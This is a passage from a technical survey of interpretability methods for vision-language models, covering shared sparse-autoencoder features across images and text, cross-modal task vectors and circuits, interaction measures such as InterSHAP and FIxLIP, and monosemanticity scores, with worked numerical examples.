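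Late alignment also isn't just a result of attaching images to a finished language model. Gemma 3's language model was trained with images from the start, and Nikankin and colleagues still found a gradual rise in alignment, though the rate differed between models. Gemma 3 does use a separate image encoder, whose vectors may have to be of a different kind from the word vectors.

### One dictionary for patches and words

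SAEs trained only on text can't find features peculiar to images. Rajaram and colleagues instead trained one SAE on LLaVA-NeXT's hidden states for both images and text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a preliminary result on LLaVA-1.5. For most of the ImageNet classes examined, the top 1% of active features for images of a class overlapped with the top 1% for text about the same class. Features that are active for nearly every input would overlap even between mismatched classes, so a comparison with mismatched classes would make this result more informative.

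The most detailed results come from *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, in which Liao, Yang and Wei studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. Each of their SAEs had 114,688 features, and a plain version used 256 of them at every position. They noticed that features in a plain SAE are often active on unrelated parts of a picture. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also be active on the grass.

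Their solution is to tell the SAE which patches belong together. They divide each picture into 20 regions by grouping patches that pay attention to each other and lie close together. The distance between patches $i$ and $j$ is:

$$d_{ij}=d^A_{ij}\cdot\left(d^S_{ij}\right)^{0.02}$$

Here $d^A$ is small if the patches attend strongly to each other on average across all layers, and $d^S$ is their distance in the picture. Both range from 0 to 1. The exponent keeps the influence of position small. If two patches are 1% of the maximum distance apart, the second factor reduces $d_{ij}$ by only 9%.

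Two penalties then encourage features to follow the regions. Let $s_{gk}$ be the strength of feature $k$ in region $g$, which is the square root of the number of patches where it is active. With $F$ features and $G$ regions, the penalties are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exclusive}}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_k\Big(\sum_g s_{gk}\Big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sum_k s_{gk}$$

Take two patches with one active feature each, and ignore the constants in front:

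| Active features | Exclusive penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same feature, same region | 2 | 1.41 |
| Different features, same region | 2 | 2 |
| Same feature, different regions | 4 | 2 |

The exclusive penalty discourages a feature from spreading over several regions, but only the group penalty encourages the patches of one region to use the same features. This fits the results Liao and colleagues got when they tested the penalties separately. The exclusive penalty alone raised the overlap between features and regions from 0.524 to 0.568, but lowered the agreement between patches in the same region from 0.199 to 0.080. With both penalties, the overlap was 0.555 and the agreement was 0.153.

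Overlap is the number of patches that a feature and its best-matching region share, divided by the number that belong to either. At layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 with the plain SAE to 0.594 with the structured one. The structured SAE also used fewer features (between 180 and 215 at a time) and still explained over 99% of the variance. However, the test regions come from the same grouping procedure as the training regions, so the gain shows that the penalties work as intended, but not that the features match objects as people would outline them.

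The penalties apply only to image patches, but Liao and colleagues argue that they also help with text, because both modalities use the same features. To test this, they collected the image regions and words that most strongly activate each feature. One model described the image regions, and another summarised each modality and judged whether the two summaries were consistent. The table gives the results for the plain SAE first and the structured SAE second. The last column is the product of the other two.

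| Layer | Features with a summary for both modalities | Share of these with consistent summaries | Consistent features as a share of all features with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2%, 72.1% | 29.4%, 33.7% | 22.7%, 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0%, 48.2% | 32.7%, 36.6% | 25.2%, 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1%, 40.4% | 32.2%, 34.8% | 21.9%, 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6%, 54.9% | 30.8%, 31.9% | 20.2%, 17.5% |

Among features that respond to both modalities, the share that are consistent is up to 4.3 percentage points higher in the structured SAE. But far fewer of its features respond to both, so consistent features make up a smaller part of the dictionary than before at three of the four layers. At layer 15, the share of features with only an image summary rose from 27% to 58%. The penalties seem to have turned many doubtful shared features into image features. This may be more accurate, but it doesn't mean the SAE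 found more shared concepts.

Most of the plain SAE's features respond to both images and text, unlike those of most SAEs trained on CLIP. But about two-thirds of the plain SAE's features that respond to both seem to mean different things in each. The structured SAE has such features too. One responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text. Examining only images or only text can therefore miss that a feature is polysemantic.

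Some of the mismatches may come from the summaries. For one feature, the image summary was "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" and the text summary was "Big Ben". The two summaries fit together, but only a judge that knows what Big Ben looks like would notice.

Other methods build the shared features into their design. *SAVERA* describes *VL-SAE* (2025) as studying image and text concepts in one shared sparse space, and takes a similar approach to connect the image model DINOv2 with Vicuna. SAVERA's training measures how strongly each feature's activations on images correlate with its activations on the matching captions, and penalises any correlation below 1. The resulting system correctly answered about 83% of questions about whether an object is present, compared with 74% for the best other connector. But its features match across modalities because the training loss penalises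 mismatches, and a learned non-linear network transforms the image features first, so the result is weak evidence about which features existing models share.

### Vectors that stand for a task

The hidden states considered so far represent what is in an input, but a model also has to represent what to do with it. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025; first released in 2024) studied how models infer a task from examples. Given "Greece : Athens" and a few similar pairs, a model can infer that it should name the capital of the next country. The examples can also be pictures with written answers.

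The task vector was the hidden state at the marker before the answer, after five examples. In a middle layer of the model Idefics2, these vectors grouped mostly by task, whether the examples were text or images. At the same layer, the vectors of the examples grouped by modality. The logit lens gave similar words for task vectors from text and from images, such as "currency" for naming a country's currency and "species" for giving an animal's Latin name.

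Luo and colleagues tested whether the model could use a task vector across modalities. They computed the vector from text examples and inserted it while the model processed a picture without instructions. They compared this with putting the text examples before the picture. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, where always giving the most common answer would score 14%.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from text | Image examples in the prompt | Task vector from images |
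|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was at most 1%, so the inserted vector must supply the task. Vectors from text worked better than vectors from images, even though the question was about an image. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give noisier task vectors because the model first has to recognise what they show. The effect also appears in Mantis-Fuyu, which was trained from scratch on images and text together and uses only a linear layer in place of a separate image encoder.

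The task vectors seem to come mostly from language. When Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the language model it was built on, the two task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.58 for mismatched tasks. When LLaVA answered questions about images, Vicuna's vectors even worked slightly better than its own (37% compared with 32%). A model can therefore apply to images something it learned from text alone.

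This study is only partly task-agnostic. Grouping the vectors requires no target answer, but the researchers chose the six tasks, marked the correct answers and used accuracy on a separate set of questions to pick the layer. A model may have many other task representations that don't transfer, and researchers using this method would find them only if they thought of the right tasks.

The task vector is also at a text position, even when the examples are images. By that point, the model has already extracted the relevant information from the images. The agreement between modalities is therefore evidence about what the model does after reading an image. It does not establish whether the representations at image positions resemble those of text.

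### Similar vectors, different components

Two inputs can have similar representations even if different parts of the network process them. Nikankin and colleagues studied this using five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In one, the model counts the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The others involve arithmetic, the order of objects in a scene, facts about people or landmarks, and mood.

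For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that is enough to do the task. They kept the activity of these components and replaced that of all others with their activity on a different prompt. They then compared the score of the right answer with that of a wrong one:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{D_{\text{circuit}}-D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}}-D_{\text{none}}}$$

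Here $D$ is the difference between the two scores, measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact or with the full model. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the full model, by 4.2 with only the circuit intact and by 0 with nothing intact, faithfulness is 0.84. They used the smallest circuit with faithfulness over 0.8, which contained about 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

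The image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, after a correction for the overlap between random circuits of the same size. They then divided each circuit into the components that process the data (the picture or the list), those that process the question, and those that produce the answer. To see whether these parts do the same job, they swapped them between the two circuits:

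| Part of the circuit | Components in common | After swapping the part |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or list | Almost none | Works no better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Works nearly as well as before |
| Answer | 38% | Works nearly as well as before |

The picture and the list need different processing, but the later parts of the two circuits are interchangeable even though they consist largely of different components. This suggests that the network has several ways to do the same thing. A search for the smallest circuit may therefore pick one of several equivalent sets of components more or less by chance, which makes the low overlap for the question harder to interpret. Comparing circuits found from two halves of the same text task would show how much overlap to expect when the modality doesn't change.

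These results fit those on task vectors. Image and text are largely interchangeable at the positions where the model processes the question and forms its answer, and least interchangeable at the image positions. The results also held for Gemma 3, which was trained on both modalities from the start, so such training doesn't guarantee that both use the same components.

In some models, image vectors may matter least in the layers where they look most like text. Nikankin and colleagues argue that image vectors become similar to text only after later positions have received most of the image information they use. This agrees with the experiment in which Rajaram and colleagues set all image positions in LLaVA-NeXT to zero after layer 12 and still got coherent descriptions.

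To make the text-like vectors available earlier, Nikankin and colleagues copied image vectors from a later layer back into an earlier one and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between the image and text versions. They chose the best layers for each case, which favours the method, and part of the gain could come from the extra computation. But the same procedure helped the text versions less in about 79% of cases, so the later image vectors' similarity to text probably contributes to the gain.

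Steering tests more directly whether image positions use text features. For 100 photographs, Kravets and colleagues tried to remove or replace an object in the model's description by subtracting or adding a text SAE's direction at the object's patches. Each result scored 2 if only the object changed, 1 if the model also invented details, and 0 if the change failed. "Localisation" in the table is how often the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on the object, after training with the SAE loss.

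| Image encoder | Localisation | Removal, without and with SAE loss | Replacement, without and with SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93% | 0.22, 1.43 | 0.06, 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20% | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.18 |

With DINOv2, text directions had almost no effect after ordinary training but worked well once training had made the image vectors text-like. They also did better than the best methods that steer the image encoder, which scored 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. With CLIP, the extra loss didn't help, probably because CLIP often stores information about an object at patches elsewhere in the picture, so changing only the object's own patches misses it. When Kravets and colleagues changed all the patches, the model described things that weren't there, such as a person standing by a fence.

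The failure after ordinary training seems at odds with the colour experiment, where vectors computed from words changed Chameleon's answers. Chameleon learned from images and text together, while Gemma stayed frozen and had to use the connecting layer's output as it was. The interventions also differed in strength, since one replaced the image vectors entirely and the other only added a direction to them. Repeating both interventions on both models would show which of these differences matters.

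## Which parts of an image and a text act together?

A model can represent an image and a text in similar ways even when they don't jointly affect its output. If someone shows it the photograph of the red bus and asks what colour London buses are, the same "bus" feature may be active for both, while the answer depends only on the question. The Bridge Score is used to find features that are active together. Measures of interaction instead compare a model's outputs with and without parts of the input.

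### What two heat maps leave out

Researchers often explain an output with a heat map, which gives each image region or word a number for its effect on the output. For a multimodal model, they may make one heat map for the image and another for the text. Suppose the bus stands next to a car, and the caption is "a bus and a car". Two models combine the words and regions as follows:

| Word and region | Model A | Model B |
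|---|---|---|
| "bus" and the bus | 0.3 | 0 |
| "bus" and the car | 0 | 0.3 |
| "car" and the bus | 0 | 0.3 |
| "car" and the car | 0.3 | 0 |

Each word and each region has a total effect of 0.3 in both models, so their heat maps are identical. Only the effects of the word-region pairs show that model B connects each word with the wrong vehicle.

Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that researchers should stop relying on separate explanations for each modality. The main example is a diagnostic model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. The heat map for the X-ray highlights cloudy areas of the lungs, and the one for the notes highlights the word "cough". Both look plausible, but they don't show whether the model combined the two signs or relied on the word alone.

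The example is weaker than the general argument. If the model ignored the X-ray completely, an accurate heat map of the X-ray would be blank. It could look informative only because software often rescales each map to make its strongest point bright. Replacing the X-ray with a blank image would also expose the shortcut, because the output wouldn't change. Agarwal proposes removing a modality as one test of an explanation. If the output changes a lot, the explanation for that modality should change too.

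In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) tested the general argument on CLIP. They combined four pictures of different objects in one image, named one to four of the objects in the text, and measured what share of an explanation linked words and pictures correctly. The heat-map method Grad-ECLIP scored 0.68 when the text named one object. When the text named all four, it scored 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected by chance, while methods that score pairs reached 0.81 to 0.92. Heat maps contain no pairs, so they were bound to do badly on this test, but the results show how little they reveal once the text names several objects.

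### Comparing four cases

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. Measuring it takes four outputs: with both inputs ($f_{IT}$), with only the image ($f_I$), with only the text ($f_T$) and with neither ($f_0$). The interaction is:

$$\Delta=f_{IT}-f_I-f_T+f_0$$

Suppose the model scores 1.0 with both inputs, 0.4 with only the image, 0.3 with only the text and 0.1 with neither. Starting from 0.1, the image alone adds 0.3 and the text alone adds 0.2. If these effects added up, the score with both would be 0.6. The actual score is 1.0, so the interaction is $1.0-0.4-0.3+0.1=0.4$. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues use the same idea in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, where they treat a cross-modal interaction as a change in the output that no single modality explains and that arises only when both are present.

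Removing one input at a time can't show whether the image and text interact. In this example, removing the image lowers the score by 0.7 and removing the text lowers it by 0.6. If the score with neither input were −0.3, both drops would be the same, but the interaction would be $1.0-0.4-0.3-0.3=0$.

An interaction can also be negative, often because the inputs carry the same information. If either the photograph or the caption is enough to recognise a bus, the scores might be 1.0 with both, 0.8 with the photograph alone, 0.9 with the caption alone and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is then −0.6, because the second input adds little once the model has the first.

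The result also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the probability of "bus" is 10% with neither input and 30% with either one alone, and that the two effects add up exactly in log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers combine evidence. The probability with both inputs is then 62%. The interaction is zero in log-odds, but in probability it is $0.62-0.30-0.30+0.10=0.12$.

### From correct answers to outputs

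Some measures of interaction need a task with correct answers, while others need only an output. The least task-agnostic is EMAP, which Hessel and Lee introduced in 2020 to find out whether interactions improve a model's performance. It replaces the model's output for image $i$ and text $j$ with the sum of an image part and a text part:

$$\hat f(x_i,y_j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k f(x_i,y_k)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k f(x_k,y_j)-\bar f$$

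The first term is the model's average output for the image over all $N$ texts, the second is its average output for the text over all images, and $\bar f$ is the average over all combinations. For example, suppose the data are photographs of a bus and a violin, each with its caption, and the model outputs 1 for matching pairs and 0 for mismatched ones. Every average is 0.5, so EMAP gives $0.5+0.5-0.5=0.5$ for all four combinations, and this additive version of the model has the same output for matching and mismatched pairs.

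The calculation needs no labels, but Hessel and Lee then compared the accuracy of the two versions, which does. On several image-text classification tasks, accuracy barely fell without the interactions. A model may still have interactions in such a case, as long as they rarely affect whether its answer is correct.

DIME, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a similar split to a single prediction, separating the additive part from the remainder and making heat maps for each. It doesn't require a correct answer, but a researcher has to choose which output to explain, such as the score for "red". MultiViz, a set of tools from Paul Pu Liang and colleagues, also requires a chosen output to measure interactions. It is somewhat more task-agnostic because another of its tools shows which inputs activate the model's internal features.

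MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, measures how much each modality contributes to an output, whether or not the output is correct. It uses Shapley values from game theory. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. In the four-case example, the image adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The text adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. The image therefore accounts for 56% of the total and the text for 44%. This example treats each modality as one unit. MM-SHAP instead computes Shapley values for individual image patches and words, then adds up their absolute values for each modality.

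These shares don't measure interactions. A model in which the image always adds 0.5 and the text always adds 0.4 would have the same shares, although its interaction is zero.

### InterSHAP

InterSHAP, from Wenderoth and colleagues, also needs an output but no correct answers, and separates the interaction between inputs from their individual contributions. In the example, adding both inputs raises the score by 0.9, of which the image alone accounts for 0.3, the text alone for 0.2 and the interaction for 0.4. The InterSHAP score is the interaction's share, $0.4/0.9\approx44\%$.

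For more than two modalities, it uses the Shapley interaction index. For modalities $i$ and $j$ out of $M$, this is:

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_S\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2(M-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of the other modalities, and $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the four-case difference when the modalities in $S$ are present. If a model also takes in sound, the index averages the image-text interaction with and without sound. It then halves this average because the sum counts each pair twice, as $\phi_{ij}$ and as $\phi_{ji}$. The number of combinations doubles with each added modality, from four for two modalities to 1,024 for ten.

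The final percentage uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the inputs reinforce or duplicate each other. In the example with the negative interaction, the three parts are 0.7, 0.8 and −0.6, and InterSHAP is $0.6/2.1\approx29\%$. For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages each interaction over all samples before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

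Wenderoth and colleagues tested the score on artificial data based on the XOR rule, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two hidden bits is 1. The score should be 100% when each modality contains one bit, because neither helps without the other, and 0% when one modality contains both bits. InterSHAP gave 99.7% and 0.0% for the rule itself. The table shows the results for a trained neural network and how far its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell when EMAP removed the interactions.

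| Where the information is | InterSHAP | Fall in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| In one modality | 0.2% | 0 points |
| Split between both | 98.0% | 43.5 points |
| Repeated in both | 38.6% | 1.8 points |
| Nowhere (random data) | 57.8% | 0.6 points |

On random data, the network's outputs depend on combinations of inputs even though these combinations predict nothing. EMAP finds almost no effect because the network performs so poorly that its performance can hardly drop. Only the first two rows test whether InterSHAP is accurate, because the last two have no known right answer.

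The evidence is less clear with more than two modalities. The score fell to 88.8% when the information was split between three modalities, and to 64.1% with four. The data may explain part of this drop. The answer is still "yes" only if exactly one bit is 1, so two modalities that each contain a 1 are enough to show that the answer is "no". The networks also learned the task less well. But the index measures only pairs of modalities, and Wenderoth and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss more complex interactions.

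They also used InterSHAP on 7,132 blood-forming cells, with measurements of 140 proteins and the RNA of 4,000 genes for each cell. The model had to recognise four cell types. InterSHAP was 1.9% when the model combined the two kinds of data at the start and 0.4% when it combined them at the end. EMAP showed no effect on performance in either case.

These averages don't show how much the interaction varied by cell type. For B-cell precursors, the rarest type, the interaction accounted for 0.45 of the total 0.52 rise in predicted probability. For the two most common types, it accounted for 0.01 or less. Only 97 of the cells were B-cell precursors, so the large interaction may not appear in a larger sample. Still, it illustrates how a model can rely on both modalities for one kind of input and on a single modality for most others.

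### Scoring pairs of words and regions

Second-order attribution divides a dual encoder's similarity score among pairs of words and image regions. Unlike a score for whole modalities, this can show which word goes with which part of a picture. The method is the most task-agnostic of these because it needs only the score the model already computes for an image and a text, without classes, questions or correct answers.

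Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the four cases. A dual encoder's score is the product of an image vector $g(a)$ and a text vector $h(b)$. If $r_a$ is a black image and $r_b$ is a text made of meaningless padding tokens, the interaction becomes:

$$\Delta=\left(g(a)-g(r_a)\right)\cdot\left(h(b)-h(r_b)\right)$$

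The first factor is the change in the image vector when the photograph replaces the black image, and the second is the change in the text vector when the caption replaces the padding.

The next step is to divide each change among the parts of the input. The method moves from the black image to the photograph in 50 small steps and measures at each step how sensitive the image vector is to each patch. Averaging these sensitivities and multiplying by the total change in the patch gives the patch's contribution, a vector $u_i$. The same procedure gives a vector $w_j$ for each word. The score for a pair is then:

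$$A_{ij}=u_i\cdot w_j$$

The pair scores add up to $\Delta$, apart from a small numerical error. Moeller and colleagues also use this sum to approximate the full similarity score. This approximation works only if the scores in the other three cases are close to zero. In the four-case example, it would mean treating 0.4 as if it were 1.0.

In OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the patch with the highest score for an object's name fell inside the object's bounding box 79.0% of the time on photographs from MS COCO. The best alternative method reached 54.6%. CLIP's training compares only whole images with whole captions, so the model learned to link words to regions without being trained to.

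Words and image regions that don't match can also lower the similarity between a text and an image. In photographs with two different objects, an object's name had a positive score with its own box in 97.1% of cases and a negative score with the other object's box in 65.6%. In a photograph of a bus and a car, for example, the word "bus" often has a negative score with the region that shows the car. Moeller and colleagues also examined cases where the method pointed mostly outside the named object's box. About half came from scenes in which certain objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields.

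A low score on this test can come from the model or from the method. With the same method, the share of correct locations for an OpenCLIP model rose from 63.3% to 83.2% after further training on MS COCO captions, so at least part of the earlier error probably came from the model. However, the method normally starts from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, not from the raw input. By that layer, a patch's vector also contains information from the rest of the image, so a high score doesn't prove that the pixels in that patch matter.

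### Learning interactions by hiding parts

FIxLIP, the method that Baniecki and colleagues introduced, hides random sets of patches and words and records the similarity score each time. It then fits the following sum to the scores:

$$\hat f(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the set of visible parts, $e_0$ is the score with everything hidden, $e_i$ is the effect of one part, and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction of two parts. Unlike the method of Moeller and colleagues, FIxLIP includes individual effects and pairs within one modality, such as two words.

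Finding which parts act together takes many measurements. A picture with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens have 25,425 possible pairs of parts. But a dual encoder processes images and texts separately, so pairing each of 1,000 partly hidden images with each of 1,000 partly hidden texts gives a million scores from only 2,000 passes through the encoders. For larger inputs, FIxLIP first selects the parts with the strongest individual effects.

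In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". The model rated the image and text as highly similar partly for the wrong reason. Separate heat maps for the image and the text could easily have hidden this.

Neither method is better on every test. When the text named all four objects, Moeller and colleagues' method linked words and pictures correctly more often (0.92, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for FIxLIP, depending on how much of the input was hidden). FIxLIP was much better at predicting how the similarity changes when parts of the input are hidden, but that test favours FIxLIP because the method learns from inputs with parts hidden in the same way.

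Pairs also can't express that "red" and "bus" both apply to one region, because that requires an interaction between three parts. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*. Their method, ParseFIxLIP, uses grammar to group words into phrases and hides each phrase as one unit. "Red bus" could then interact with the region as one phrase.

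The main reason for grouping text fragments was that hiding only part of a medical term leaves meaningless text. For example, BiomedCLIP, a dual encoder for medical images, splits "saddle embolus" (a blood clot where an artery divides) into fragments such as "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". With short captions, grouping the fragments improved the average score for identifying important parts from 0.73 to 0.79. With captions of more than 30 words, the original fragments did slightly better.

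Grouping also has a cost. If "left" and "kidney" always disappear together, the explanation can't show whether the model pays any attention to "left".

### What stands in for a missing input?

All these methods need the model's outputs for inputs with a part missing. A model such as CLIP can't run on half of an image-text pair, so the methods replace the missing image or word, each with something different. InteractionLIME is an older method that also fits a simple model to partly hidden inputs. The table uses the version that Moeller and colleagues rebuilt.

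| Method | In place of image content | In place of text |
|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | Black image | Padding tokens |
| InteractionLIME | Average colour of the picture | Padding tokens |
| FIxLIP | A uniform colour, usually close to grey | Nothing: the model skips the hidden words |
| EMAP | Other images in the dataset | Other texts in the dataset |

The choice of replacement image can change the result even if the model and the original image-text pair stay the same. In the four-case example, suppose the text-alone score of 0.3 came from pairing the text with a black image. A blurred version of the photograph would leave some of the bus visible, so that score might be 0.7 instead, and the score with neither input might rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The interaction would then fall from 0.4 to $1.0-0.4-0.7+0.2=0.1$.

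The similarity score for a pair with both image and text hidden is not a natural zero point, because it also depends on how the model reacts to an unusual input. Baniecki and colleagues found that some partly hidden pairs had a lower similarity than pairs with everything hidden.

On the XOR rule, the single-sample version of InterSHAP gave 1.8% and 96.9% instead of 0% and 100%. Wenderoth and colleagues think the way they hid the inputs probably caused these errors. The errors are small, but the data consisted of simple lists of numbers, for which a plausible replacement is easier to find than for part of a photograph.

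The choice of what to hide together had a clearer effect in BiomedCLIP. For the caption "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", hiding word fragments or words one at a time made the general term "angiogram" look important. When Rymarski and colleagues hid "saddle embolus" as one phrase, most of the importance moved to that diagnosis. This is a single example, but the model, image and caption were the same each time.

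None of this isolates the effect of what replaces the hidden parts of an input. Baniecki and colleagues list other options, such as deleting words or using a special token for unknown words, but their experiments vary how much they hide, not what replaces it.

FIxLIP's main way to make unrealistic inputs rarer is to hide fewer parts of the image and text. A setting $p$ gives the probability that each part stays visible. For an image with 49 patches and a text with 11 tokens, an average of 30 parts remain visible at $p=0.5$ and 42 at $p=0.7$, so the inputs at $p=0.7$ are closer to what the model was trained on. Explanations computed at $p=0.7$ also predicted the scores of inputs at $p=0.3$ much better than explanations computed at $p=0.3$ predicted scores at $p=0.7$. In the test with several objects, the setting changed the results by only a few hundredths. Even at a high $p$, the hidden parts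 still have to be replaced with something.

Another remedy is to use real content, as EMAP does by pairing each image with other captions. These pairs can also be unusual, such as a photograph of a bus with a caption about a violin. Moeller and colleagues made more realistic changes by replacing one object in a caption with another plausible one. In 100 pairs that they annotated by hand, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score linking the word to the object's region. But this measures the effect of "bus" relative to a particular replacement, so "tram" may produce a much smaller change than "violin".

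Researchers could therefore repeat the measurement with several replacements, such as a black or grey image and photographs of other streets, and report the range of results. If "bus" and the bus region have a strong positive interaction every time, the link doesn't depend on any one replacement. If the sign changes from one replacement to another, reporting a single number would be misleading.

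## How can one tell whether a reported link between modalities is real?

Suppose an SAE trained on CLIP's vectors has a feature that is active for both photographs of buses and captions about them. CLIP may really represent buses this way, but the feature could also be an accident of the SAE's random starting weights, or it might respond to violins too, in examples nobody looked at. Researchers have several tests for ruling out such explanations, though the easiest test to run provides the weakest evidence.

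### Accurate reconstruction

Most SAE studies report how well the SAE rebuilds the model's vectors. A common measure is explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. The measure is 1 if every reconstruction is perfect, and 0 if the SAE does no better than returning the average vector every time.

Features that explain only a small part of the variance in the vectors can't show much about the rest, but even features that explain most of it may not mean anything. The structured SAE of Liao and colleagues explained almost all of the variance, yet most of its features that responded to both images and text had mismatched summaries.

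### Coherent meaning

A better test is whether the inputs that activate a feature have something in common. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this for images. A second image encoder turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$. They rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the monosemanticity score is:

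$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m}$$

This is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight for pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Suppose a feature's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of buses, 0.5 on a violin and 0 on a kitchen:

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
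| First bus and second bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| First bus and violin | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second bus and violin | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Any pair with the kitchen | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 1.7 | | 0.81 |

The score is $0.81/1.7\approx0.48$. If the violin's activation were only 0.1, it would be 0.75.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs and used the image model DINOv2 as the second encoder. In CLIP's last layer, no entry of the original vectors scored above 0.01. The best feature scored 0.82 in an SAE with as many features as the vectors have entries, and 1.00 in an SAE with 64 times as many. But the average score in the larger SAE was only 0.13, according to the preprint's appendix.

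They also checked the score against human judgement by showing participants the 16 images that most activated each of two features and asking which set was more consistent. The majority of three answers agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The study used pairs from across this whole range. Most features in one SAE have fairly similar scores, so agreement would be lower for two features picked at random.

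The comparison puts CLIP's original entries at a disadvantage because each has some value for every image. After rescaling, a typical image has an activation of about 0.5. With tens of thousands of images, these typical ones outweigh the few at the top, so the score is close to the average similarity of all images. This explains why the original entries have almost identical scores, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. An entry whose top 16 images all showed koalas could still score 0.01. SAEs had a much smaller advantage, or none, in the studies by Rajaram and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, which used only the strongest activations.

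The score does show that SAE features are far more coherent than chance, but coherence can fall as reconstruction improves. Increasing the number of active features per image from one to 50 raised the variance explained by the SAE from 31.3% to 74.9% but lowered the average score from 0.37 to 0.07.

### Who judges the similarity?

The monosemanticity score depends heavily on the second encoder. Replacing DINOv2 with a CLIP model raises the average score of CLIP's original entries from 0.01 to 0.48. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) attribute this to the narrow cone in which CLIP's image vectors lie. The average similarity between two random images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in the generative model BLIP-2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. For the same SAEs, scores were also highest with CLIP as the second encoder and lowest with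 DINOv3.

One way to correct for this is to measure how far a score lies between chance and 1. For one of Pach and colleagues' SAEs, the average is 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP:

$$\frac{0.23-0.01}{1-0.01}\approx0.22,\qquad\frac{0.62-0.48}{1-0.48}\approx0.27$$

The two encoders now give similar results. Their results also matched people's judgments about equally often in the user study, so the choice of encoder seems to affect how high the scores are more than how they rank.

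Circularity is a harder problem. Suppose CLIP places photographs of dolls close to photographs of dollar signs because the words look alike. A feature that responds to both mixes two concepts, but another CLIP model might make the same error and give the feature a high score. DINOv2 is safer for scoring CLIP's features because it learned from images without captions. But it may not group a photograph of a bus, a child's drawing of a bus and the printed word "bus" together, and it would then give low scores to the features that connect pictures with language.

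Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score does not need a second encoder. It compares the sets of features that are active for two images. If one bus photograph activates "bus", "red" and "wet street" and another activates "bus", "red" and "tram", they share two of four distinct features, so their overlap is 0.5. A feature's score is the average overlap among the images that activate it. On DINOv3, the Tversky score correlated strongly with the monosemanticity score (above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs), while on CLIP the correlation varied more.

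However, this score evaluates the SAE using the SAE's own features. A feature that is active for every image would raise the overlap of all pairs. The score also penalises concepts that occur in many settings. For example, a good feature for "red" would be active for buses, apples and lipstick, which share few other features.

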